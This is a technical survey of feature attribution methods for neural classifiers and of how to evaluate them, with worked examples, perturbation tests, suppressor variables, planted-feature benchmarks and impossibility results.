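# Evaluating feature attribution methods for neural classifiers under imbalanced, high-dimensional and coarsely labelled data

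## Attribution methods, the tests applied to them and three difficult kinds of data

Feature attribution is a way of explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a trained classifier and one input, such as a photograph, a patient record or a sentence, and scores each feature of that input (a pixel, a blood value, a word) for its contribution to the classifier's output. Together these scores are called the attribution, and for images people usually draw them as a heatmap over the picture. Developers use attributions to find out why a classifier makes mistakes, and a doctor might use one to learn which part of a scan led to an automatic diagnosis. Both need correct scores, but nobody can read these directly from a network with millions of weights, so researchers have built tests for attribution methods. The tests have weaknesses, which matter most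 when one class is rare, labelled examples are few or labels are vague.

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave a photograph of several sheep to ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and the output included "cow". They then scored every pixel for its contribution to that output, and the high scores lay on a black sheep. The network had recognised only the white animals as sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training photographs may have contained few black sheep, which would explain the mistake and suggest adding more as a remedy. But the inference rests on a heatmap, and another attribution method might have produced a different one.

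### Notation and a small classifier

Write $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ for an input with $d$ features and $f(x)$ for the classifier's output for one class. The output may be a probability or the raw score from which the network computes the probability. An attribution is a list of numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$. Most methods compare $x$ with a reference input $x'$, or baseline, which stands for the absence of information; a black image is a common choice. Many methods also aim at completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs:

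$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

A classifier small enough to check by hand will help with what follows. It has four features between 0 and 1, and its output is

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5\,x_1 x_2 + 0.3\,x_3.$$

Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are multiplied, each affects the output only when the other is nonzero. The classifier ignores $x_4$. The output is 0.9 for the input $(1,1,1,1)$ and 0.1 for a reference input of four zeros, so the scores in a complete attribution must sum to 0.8.

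### The main attribution methods

The attribution that takes the least computation is the **gradient**, $\phi_i = \partial f / \partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output changes when feature $i$ changes a little. **Gradient times input** multiplies this by the feature's value, giving $\phi_i = x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, the result is $w_i x_i$, the feature's term in the sum. As Koenen and Wright (2024) stress in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, the plain gradient measures sensitivity and does not divide the output among the features, so it is a poor guide to how much a feature contributed.

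Both versions fail where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature gets no credit, even though it alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, **integrated gradients**, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference input to the actual one:

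$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha .$$

The average gradient on the line from 0 to 2 is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the feature its full credit of 1. Completeness holds in general, and in practice 20 to 300 points along the line approximate the integral. However, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ means that a feature equal to its reference value always scores zero, so with a black reference image no black pixel can count as important. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem with expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over many reference inputs from the training data.

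**Shapley values** come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For attribution, the features are the players. Suppose that features join the input one at a time in random order, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

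Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is the set already present, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. In the small classifier, $x_1$ adds 0.5 if $x_2$ is already present and nothing if it is not. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so $x_1$ gets 0.25.

The formula does not specify the output when a feature is absent, and most classifiers need a value for every feature. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced **SHAP**, which takes $v(S)$ to be the expected output given the values of the features in $S$. The starting point is then the average output over a set of reference data, which SHAP users call background data. For a linear model with independent features, the attribution is $w_i (x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i])$,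 so a feature at its average value scores zero however large its weight. The choice of reference data can therefore change a result greatly. If $x_3$ averages 0.8 in the reference data for the small classifier, its attribution falls from 0.30 to 0.06.

Absent features can take either values that fit the features still present or values drawn from the reference data regardless of those features. The two approaches give the same result only if the features are independent, according to Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Computing Shapley values exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP therefore estimates them by weighted regression on a sample of subsets. TreeSHAP computes them exactly for models that consist of decision trees.

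Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ even when both are computed exactly. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero reference and the input $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value along the whole line from the reference to the input, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan admit that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

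**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** works backward through the network, as Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, describe. The output neuron starts with relevance $f(x)$. Every neuron $k$ then passes its relevance $R_k$ down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

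$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k ,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection to $k$. Suppose that $R_k = 6$ and that two input neurons contributed 4 and −1. They receive 8 and −2, and the total is still 6. Positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it. When the denominator comes close to zero the numbers explode, so the common ε-rule adds a small stabilising constant. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used this rule for the last layer of networks that classify tissue images, with red for pixels in favour of a class and blue for pixels against it. LRP is strictly a set of constraints that several rules satisfy, so the name alone does not fix the numbers. DeepLIFT is a close relative that passes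 back differences from the activations on a reference input.

**Class activation maps (CAM)** and **Grad-CAM** apply to convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer holds a stack of small feature maps $A^k$, one for each visual pattern $k$. In networks that average every map and feed the averages straight to the output, CAM weights each map by its connection $w_k^c$ to class $c$ and adds them up: $L^c = \sum_k w_k^c A^k$. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to other architectures by computing the weights from gradients of the class score $y^c$:

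$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big),$$

with $Z$ the number of positions in a map. The maximum keeps only evidence in favour of the class. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in their networks, and software stretches it to the size of the photograph. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels one cell covers a square of 16 by 16, and a small lesion could disappear inside it. The values do not add up to the output either.

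**Occlusion** needs no access to the inside of the network. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) slid a grey square across an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. For a patch $p$ the attribution is

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered}).$$

RISE, the method behind the sheep heatmap, runs the classifier on many copies of the image, each with a random set of regions hidden. A pixel scores highly if the output tends to be high when that pixel is visible. LIME also runs the classifier on altered copies of the input, then fits a linear model to the outputs and uses its coefficients as attributions.

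**Attention weights** set how strongly a layer draws on each part of the input. Some networks, above all transformers, compute them while running, so they are available without extra computation, and many people treat them as attributions. However, a large weight need not mean a large contribution to the output, because an attention weight describes one step inside the network and quite different weights can lead to nearly the same prediction.

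For the small classifier at $(1,1,1,1)$, with a zero reference, the methods give these attributions:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.80 |

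Gradient times input and occlusion count the joint effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$ twice, once for each feature. Integrated gradients and Shapley values split it between the two features, which moves $x_3$ from third place to first. No row contains an error. Sarpong and Commey conclude from cases like this that disagreement between two methods is evidence about the classifier only if both use the same reference and the same definition of an absent feature.

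### Comparison with ground truth, perturbation and stability

An evaluator who has a ground truth, meaning an independent record of which features matter, can compare the attribution with it directly. For photographs, this record is often a box that people drew around the object. In the pointing game, an attribution scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box, and the result is the share of attributions that score hits. Intersection over union divides the area shared by the highest-scoring pixels and the marked region by the total area the two cover. Both measure localization, which is how well the attribution matches what people marked. Faithfulness is how well it matches what the classifier uses, which can lie outside the marked region, since a classifier may well recognise a car by the road under it. Evaluators can also construct data in which they decide which features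 determine the label, though what counts as ground truth is still disputed.

A perturbation test needs no such record. In the deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues, the evaluator removes features from the highest attribution to the lowest, replacing each with a neutral value, and plots the output against the fraction removed. If the ranking is good, the output drops early and the area under the curve is small. For the small classifier, with zero as the neutral value, Shapley values put $x_3$ first, then $x_1$ and $x_2$ (a tie, which makes no difference here), then $x_4$. The output goes from 0.9 to 0.6, then to 0.1, and stays there. Each step is a quarter of the horizontal axis, so the area is

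$$0.25 \left( \tfrac{0.9 + 0.6}{2} + \tfrac{0.6 + 0.1}{2} + \tfrac{0.1 + 0.1}{2} + \tfrac{0.1 + 0.1}{2} \right) = 0.325 .$$

Other orders give other areas:

| Order of removal | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: 3, 1, 2, 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Occlusion: 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.350 |
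| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 0.9 | 0.575 | 0.333 | 0.175 | 0.1 | 0.396 |

The last row is the chance level, the average score of an attribution that carries no information. An area means little without it. None of the methods gives the best order in the table. Once $x_1$ has been removed, the product is zero and removing $x_2$ has no further effect, so it is better to remove $x_3$ next. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) prove in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that Shapley order need not be the best when features interact, although it is the best for logistic regression and similar models. They interpret a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier no longer recognises the bird. This interpretation works only if the output starts near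 1 and ends near 0.

The insertion test starts from the neutral input and restores features from the highest attribution to the lowest, so a larger area is better. The Shapley order reaches 0.55, the occlusion order 0.525, and the order 1, 3, 2, 4, which did best under deletion, only 0.475. The chance level is again 0.396. So the two tests can rank the same attributions in opposite ways, even for a classifier simple enough to write on one line.

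The choice of neutral value also affects the results. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) lists three common choices, each with a drawback. An average colour barely changes pixels already close to that colour, random noise adds sharp detail unlike anything in the training images, and blurring may leave much of the information in place. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko used a constant colour for deletion. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because an oval patch of real pixels on a plain background can make a network classify the image as a balloon. Deletion and insertion use only the order of the attributions, while Sensitivity-n also uses their sizes. It removes random sets of $n$ features and measures the correlation between the sum of their attributions and the change in output.

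Stability tests ask how much an attribution changes when something of little importance changes. Max-sensitivity looks for the largest change within a small distance $r$ of the input:

$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \; \|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\| .$$

The gradient is unstable on the one-variable function above. It is 1 at $x = 0.99$ and 0 at $x = 1.01$, though the output hardly differs. An evaluator can also retrain the classifier with another random seed or data sample and compare the attributions, but retraining may change the classifier itself, and a faithful attribution should change with it. A method can be perfectly stable but useless, for example if it always gives every pixel the same score.

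### Precision, recall, AUROC and AUPRC

Many evaluations use a sorted list of positive and negative items. The items can be patients ranked by a classifier's output, or features ranked by their attributions. Precision is the share of positives among the items above a cut-off. Recall is the share of all positives that are above the cut-off.

The other two measures cover every cut-off at once. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the share of negatives above the cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive ranks above a randomly chosen negative, and its chance level is 0.5. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each positive's position. Its chance level is roughly the share of positives in the list.

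AUROC and AUPRC can give very different impressions of the same attribution. Suppose 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, and an attribution ranks 40 irrelevant features first and the 10 relevant ones directly after them. Its AUROC is 950/990, or 0.96, which looks excellent, but its AUPRC is only about 0.12. That is still far above the chance level of 0.01, so the attribution does carry information, but someone who inspects only the top 40 features will find none of the relevant ones.

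### Three difficult kinds of data

**Class imbalance** is a large difference in how often the classes occur. If 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease, the ill patients are the minority class and the healthy ones are the majority class. A classifier that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate but has zero recall for the disease. A related case is a rare kind of example within a common class, such as a black sheep in the class "sheep".

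**High-dimensional data** have many features relative to the number of labelled examples. Gene expression data are the standard example, since a cancer study may measure the activity of 20,000 genes in a few hundred patients. Even if none of those genes were related to the disease, about 200 would pass a statistical test at the 1% level by chance. With so few patients, many classifiers can also fit the data equally well while relying on different genes.

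A **coarse label** is less detailed than the explanation that people want from the classifier. It takes two forms, and the first is a broad category. For example, a photograph of a great horned owl may be labelled "animal", "bird" or "great horned owl". Label granularity means how specific the label is. A beak and feathers are enough to tell birds from mammals, so an attribution for "bird" may well leave out the ear tufts that a birdwatcher uses to identify this owl.

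The other form is a single label for a whole collection of parts. A pathologist marks a tissue slide as "tumour", and software cuts the slide into thousands of small, unlabelled tiles. Training on such data is called multiple instance learning (MIL), in which the slide is a bag and the tiles are its instances. Ordinary image classifiers are trained on similar labels, which usually show that a photograph contains a cow but not where it is. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to locate objects with networks trained on such labels.

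### Why an explanation can look bad

If a heatmap highlights the background, or its deletion area is no better than chance, the classifier may have learned the wrong thing. If ResNet50 takes black wool as a sign of a cow, a heatmap for the class "cow" that highlights a black sheep is correct, even if it looks odd.

An attribution method can also misreport a good classifier. Integrated gradients with a black reference image would give black wool little or no credit, however much the network relied on it, and the heatmap would highlight the grass or the sky instead. A plain gradient can vanish because the network's output has levelled off.

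The score may also be at fault. Scoring against a box around the car penalises a heatmap that correctly shows the classifier relying on the road. In the small classifier, the Shapley values are exact, but a feature order that no method produced scores better than they do on the deletion test.

The three causes are hard to separate in practice. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that none of the empirical tests they could think of distinguished a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method or from side effects of altering the data, so they turned to mathematical axioms. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) compares the curve for removing the most relevant regions first with the curve for removing the least relevant first, and describes the area between them as an indicator of the heatmap, the classifier and the removal procedure together.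 An evaluator cannot tell from such a number alone which of the three to repair.

An evaluator can still make progress by checking only one of them. For the sheep, the evaluator could collect more photographs of black sheep and count how often ResNet50 classifies them as cows, which requires no heatmap. If it does so regularly, the classifier is at fault and the heatmap was probably right. If it classifies the other black sheep correctly, wool colour is a poor explanation, and both the heatmap and the original photograph need to be re-examined.

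## Deciding what a correct attribution would be

An evaluator needs some idea of what a correct heatmap would look like before calling one wrong. A correct attribution could show which features the classifier uses, or which features carry information about the label. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the two differ. A network learns to detect cancer in X-ray images from a general hospital and a cancer centre, and the centre prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images. Cancer is more common among the centre's patients, so the timestamp predicts the label. If the network uses only the tumour, an attribution showing what the network uses must not highlight the timestamp, but a list of informative features would include it. A radiologist's outline of the tumour would be a third standard, with its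 own problems.

Matching the classifier is faithfulness, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines separately for each input. On the data side, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) counts a feature as important if it has a statistical dependency with the label. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use this idea as a requirement for attribution methods, the statistical association property:

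$$\phi_j \text{ marks } x_j \text{ as important} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \text{ and } y \text{ are statistically dependent.}$$

They argue that people already assume this property when they use attributions to debug a model, look for disease genes or pick a treatment target.

### Suppressor variables

Two features are enough to bring the standards into conflict, as Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show. Let the label $y$ be $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, let $\eta$ be noise that has nothing to do with $y$, and let

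$$x_1 = y + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta .$$

A classifier that sees only $x_2$ cannot beat chance. One that sees only $x_1$ does better, but the noise causes mistakes. Subtracting one from the other removes the noise completely:

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = y + \eta - \eta = y .$$

So the best linear model has weights $(1, -1)$ and makes no errors. It gives $x_2$ as much weight as $x_1$, although $x_2$ on its own carries no information about the label. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model needs age to correct the reading.

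The cancellation need not be perfect. Suppose the noise in the two features is normally distributed with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The optimal linear weights are then proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{1} - \mu_{-1})$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise and the class means differ by $(2, 0)$. Multiplying out gives

$$w \;\propto\; \left(1,\; -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\right).$$

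The weight on $x_2$ is zero only when the noise in the two features is uncorrelated. When the noise has variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weight is $-1.01$, slightly larger in magnitude than the weight on the informative feature. Including $x_2$ raises the accuracy from 87% to 97%, so a well-trained model should use it.

For the simple version, take an example with $y = 1$ and $\eta = 2$, so that $x = (3, 2)$, and let the noise be normal with variance 4. The attributions are:

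| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley values, absent features drawn regardless of the others | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley values, absent features fitted to those present | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Covariance of each feature with the output | 1 | 0 |

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) say in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the versions in the two Shapley rows should depend on the application. In their comparison, one version works better for credit scoring and the other for biological discovery. But even the version that is true to the data gives the suppressor, $x_2$, some credit. Knowing $x_2$ alone does not change the expected output, but once $x_1$ is known, $x_2$ removes the remaining uncertainty about $y$ and receives half of the credit for that contribution.

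Only the last row has the statistical association property, but it describes $f$ poorly because it ignores $x_2$. If $x_2$ rises from 2 to 3 while $x_1$ stays the same, the output falls from 1 to 0. A perturbation test would therefore penalise the last row, while a test against the informative features would penalise all the others. No single test can assess both how well an attribution describes $f$ and whether it identifies the informative features. Wilming and colleagues also prove that removing a feature and measuring the loss in performance assigns importance to the suppressor, so perturbation tests favour methods that also do so.

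One could reply that a weight of $-1$ is a faithful report of the model. If the instrument recording $x_2$ broke and always returned zero, the classifier would start to make mistakes, and an engineer would want to know that in advance. Haufe and colleagues answer that it is unclear what "using" a feature means here, because the output equals $y$ and is statistically independent of $x_2$. Changing the source of the noise in the real world would change $x_1$ and $x_2$ together without changing the output. Both sides are right, but about different interventions, since editing one feature alone does change the output.

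The reply is a defence of the methods, but not of the way many people read their results. A high score for age in the disease model would not show that age is a risk factor. Nor would a high score for a protected attribute such as race prove that a model discriminates, since the model may be removing that attribute's influence from other features. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) addresses ways to reduce the scores that suppressors receive. This helps someone studying the disease but makes the methods less useful to the engineer with the broken instrument.

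### Making a classifier use a known feature

If the classifier is the target, the evaluator needs a network whose inner workings are at least partly known. Zhou and colleagues get one by altering the training data in two steps. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so that a classifier relying on the original content can expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r).$$

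Then they plant a new feature, for example a watermark on every image whose new label is positive. A network that clearly exceeds $p^*$ must be using the watermark. With $r = 0.5$, the labels are coin flips, so a network that ignored the watermark would have less than a one in $10^{40}$ chance of reaching 95% accuracy on 200 test images.

The score is the share of the total attribution that falls in the planted region $F$:

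$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\phi_i|}.$$

The region has to include every place where an image of any class could have carried a planted feature, because a network can also recognise a class by a missing watermark.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to separate similar bird species, using images with random labels and one of five planted changes: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a shift in brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so a correct attribution for these would lie almost entirely inside the changed region. SHAP came closest, placing 69% of its attribution there on average. An evenly spread attribution would have scored 40%, the average share of the image that the region covered. Attention weights did worse in a similar test on beer reviews, where the only clue to the label was whether all articles had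 been changed to "the" or "a". The network was over 97% accurate, but the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention.

Coin-flip labels remove the class imbalance that the evaluator wanted to study. If 10 of 1,000 patients are ill, reassignment with $r = 0.5$ produces about 500 positive labels. Drawing random labels at the original rate of 1% preserves the imbalance. But accuracy is then weak evidence that the network uses the watermark, so the evaluator has to use recall or AUROC instead.

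Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, use a weaker kind of ground truth, namely that a feature matters more to one network than to another. Their benchmark, BAM, has 100,000 images made by pasting objects from ten classes into ten kinds of scene, in every combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about the chance level, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. A pasted dog should therefore receive much more attribution in the object network than in the scene network. The ranking of methods depended on the comparison chosen. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the networks of the heatmap methods. The plain gradient showed little difference, but did well on another score, which counts how often the scene network's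 attribution for a region is lower when an object covers it.

Yang and Kim also varied how many scene classes contained a dog, reasoning that a dog found in only one class is a better clue. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could ignore even a perfect clue and rely on the scenery. In this case, the evidence suggests the network did use the dog, because when the dog appeared only in bamboo forests, removing it cut accuracy for that class from 97% to 78%. Nobody could have known this from the design of the data without testing the trained network.

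### A perfect classifier that ignores planted features

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network can ignore features designed to distinguish the classes. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on two images, one per class. The first had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the second had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly. It was still 100% correct when shown only the objects at the edge, but its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when it was shown only the central objects, which indicates that it had learned to ignore them.

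A benchmark that treats both objects as ground truth would penalise a correct attribution for leaving out the central one. This problem undermines any benchmark that relies on synthetic data alone, because the design determines only which features a network could use. Training on one image per class is extreme, but a network trained on high-dimensional data can similarly rely on only some of the informative features. Zhou and colleagues avoid most of this problem by assigning labels at random, so that nothing outside the planted region is informative. Their network might still use only one corner of the watermark. Summing the attribution over the whole region avoids penalising a method that correctly highlights that corner, but it also hides the error of a method that highlights the wrong one.

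AttributionLab addresses this by designing the network along with the data and setting its weights by hand. Its main example is a network with 17 layers and about 675,000 weights that counts coloured pixels. Small groups of neurons output 1 if a pixel's red, green and blue values match a given colour, later layers add up the matches, and the colour with the most pixels determines the class. Every coloured pixel counts equally. The signs of the correct attributions are also known, because pixels of one colour lower the probability of the other colours' classes.

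In this setting, integrated gradients and occlusion failed with a black reference but passed with the true background, a dark grey that few people could tell from black. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues also made the network respond erratically to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may do. The correlation between the insertion test's ranking of methods and the correct ranking then fell from 0.42 to 0.02. For the deletion test, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

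A hand-built pixel counter is very different from a network that learned its weights from photographs, so a method's success in AttributionLab is only weak evidence of how it will behave on such a network. Failure there does show that the method is not faithful in general, or not with those settings.

### Nonlinear tasks and visible watermarks

The suppressor example is linear, and networks might behave differently. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested this with small images containing a T, an L or both, each made of four blocks. One task was linear and three were nonlinear. In the first nonlinear task, the shapes multiplied the background. In the second, they moved and rotated at random. In the third, both shapes appeared and the label depended on whether they had the same sign. The background was plain noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring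 pixels similar, so pixels beside a shape are correlated with the noise inside it and can act as suppressors.

Across 16 attribution methods and three kinds of classifier, no method was consistently best, and scores were usually worse with smoothed noise than with plain noise. With smoothed noise, a simple edge detector that has no access to the classifier beat nearly all the methods on two of the nonlinear tasks. In one of these, the task with moving shapes, the shapes stood out strongly, which makes an edge detector look better than it would on most real images. The attributions were often a poor guide to the informative pixels, but the benchmark cannot show whether crediting the background misrepresents the classifier, which may well use background pixels to cancel noise.

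The task with two signed shapes also reveals a weakness in the data-side standard. Each pixel of a shape is positive as often as negative in both classes, so individual pixels are independent of the label and are informative only in combination. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a similar counterexample, where a measure that scores one feature at a time assigns zero importance to both relevant features. A ground truth for informative features therefore has to come from how the data arose or from tests of several features together.

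A more direct test of whether attributions reflect what a network has learned is to keep the test images fixed and change the training. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, did this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. They trained networks in three settings:

- In the confounded setting, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful clue.
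- In the balanced setting, half of each class had it.
- In the remaining setting, no training image had it.

The networks did learn different things. Those trained in the confounded setting had an AUROC of 0.92 on similar test images and 0.79 on balanced ones, while those trained in the balanced setting had 0.89 on both. The heatmaps hardly showed this difference. In all three settings, the watermark's area received about twice the image's average attribution when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variance in this ratio, depending on the method, while whether the training had been confounded or balanced explained 2% to 3%.

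Some of this attribution may be faithful. A network from the balanced setting might use the watermark to subtract it from the animal underneath. The watermark received the most attribution in networks that had never seen one, but it also lowered their AUROC, from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on confounded ones. A further experiment is harder to explain as faithful attribution. The researchers reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values, and trained new networks, which were about equally accurate. The pictures were the same, yet Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule of LRP now gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark. This is probably because these methods multiply by the pixel's value or by its distance from a reference, so in the original coding a bright pixel scores highly partly because its value is large.

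The study covers only one type of convolutional network and default settings, and it uses absolute attributions, which would hide a change of sign. Even so, it weakens the popular use of heatmaps as evidence of what a network relies on. A heatmap that highlights a watermark does not show that the network used the watermark, unless a network for which the watermark was uninformative gives a clearly different heatmap.

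### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that better experiments cannot remove. They consider someone who wants to know how the output responds when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its present value, for instance whether a higher income would raise or lower a loan applicant's score. This person sees only the attribution. The main theorem has three conditions:

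- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
- The feature is continuous, and the reference data include values of it more than $\delta$ away from the present one.
- The possible models include every one that behaves in either of the two ways near the input and consists of a few linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

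Let sensitivity be the probability of recognising a rising model, and specificity the probability of recognising a falling one, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Then any rule for deciding from the attribution satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

and tossing a coin does equally well.

Even with a single feature, two models can receive the same attribution but respond in opposite directions to a small change in the input. Suppose the input is $x = 1$ and the reference is 0. Model A is 0 up to $x = 0.5$ and then rises with slope 1. Model B rises to 1 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls with slope $-1$. Both equal 0 at the reference and 0.5 at the input, so every complete method must give the feature a score of 0.5 in both models. But a small increase in $x$ from 1 raises the output of A and lowers that of B. A score of zero does not show that a feature is irrelevant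 either, since *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) contains models in which the only relevant feature has a SHAP score of zero.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

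Attributions do reveal how a linear model's output responds to changes in its features. The gradient gives the right answer for sufficiently small changes. For larger ones, the evaluator can skip attributions and run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether changes of 5% in ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%, provided the output never changes faster than the input. The same calculation gives 5 runs for one pixel and about 200 million for 20, so an exhaustive search for joint effects is infeasible in high-dimensional data. The theorem does not affect the use of Shapley values to divide the output among the features.

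Strongly correlated features are common in gene data, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking of such features from a single model can be both faithful and stable. Retraining with another random seed can change which of two correlated features the model relies on more.

### A procedure for choosing the target

1. **Write down the question and the decision that depends on it.** "Does the network respond to the timestamp?" is about the classifier. "Which genes are associated with the disease?" is about the data. "Which treatment would help?" is about the effect of acting on the world, and Haufe and colleagues point out that attributions cannot answer it without causal knowledge.

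2. **Look for a direct answer.** If the timestamp is already under suspicion, run the network on the same X-rays with and without it. Attributions are worth testing when nobody can list the suspects in advance.

3. **For a question about the classifier, build a case in which its use of a feature is certain.** Plant a feature that resembles the likely suspects in size, contrast and rarity, and confirm on altered images that the network depends on it. Zhou and colleagues recommend such a dry run before any analysis of the real model. Add a control network for which the same feature is uninformative. Then choose a measure of faithfulness that fits the question, because the measures can contradict each other. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present, both are present, and an explanation names only $x_1$. Removing $x_1$ changes nothing, so the explanation fails a test of whether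 the named features are necessary. Keeping only $x_1$ also changes nothing, so it passes a test of whether they are sufficient. Completeness is no substitute, since, as Sarpong and Commey note, methods designed to be complete pass that check trivially.

4. **For a question about the data, use data whose origin is known.** Include correlated noise, so that suppressors can occur, and features that matter only in combination. Benchmarks with thousands of decoy features follow the same principle. Count credit for a suppressor as an error here, but do not conclude that the method misreports the classifier.

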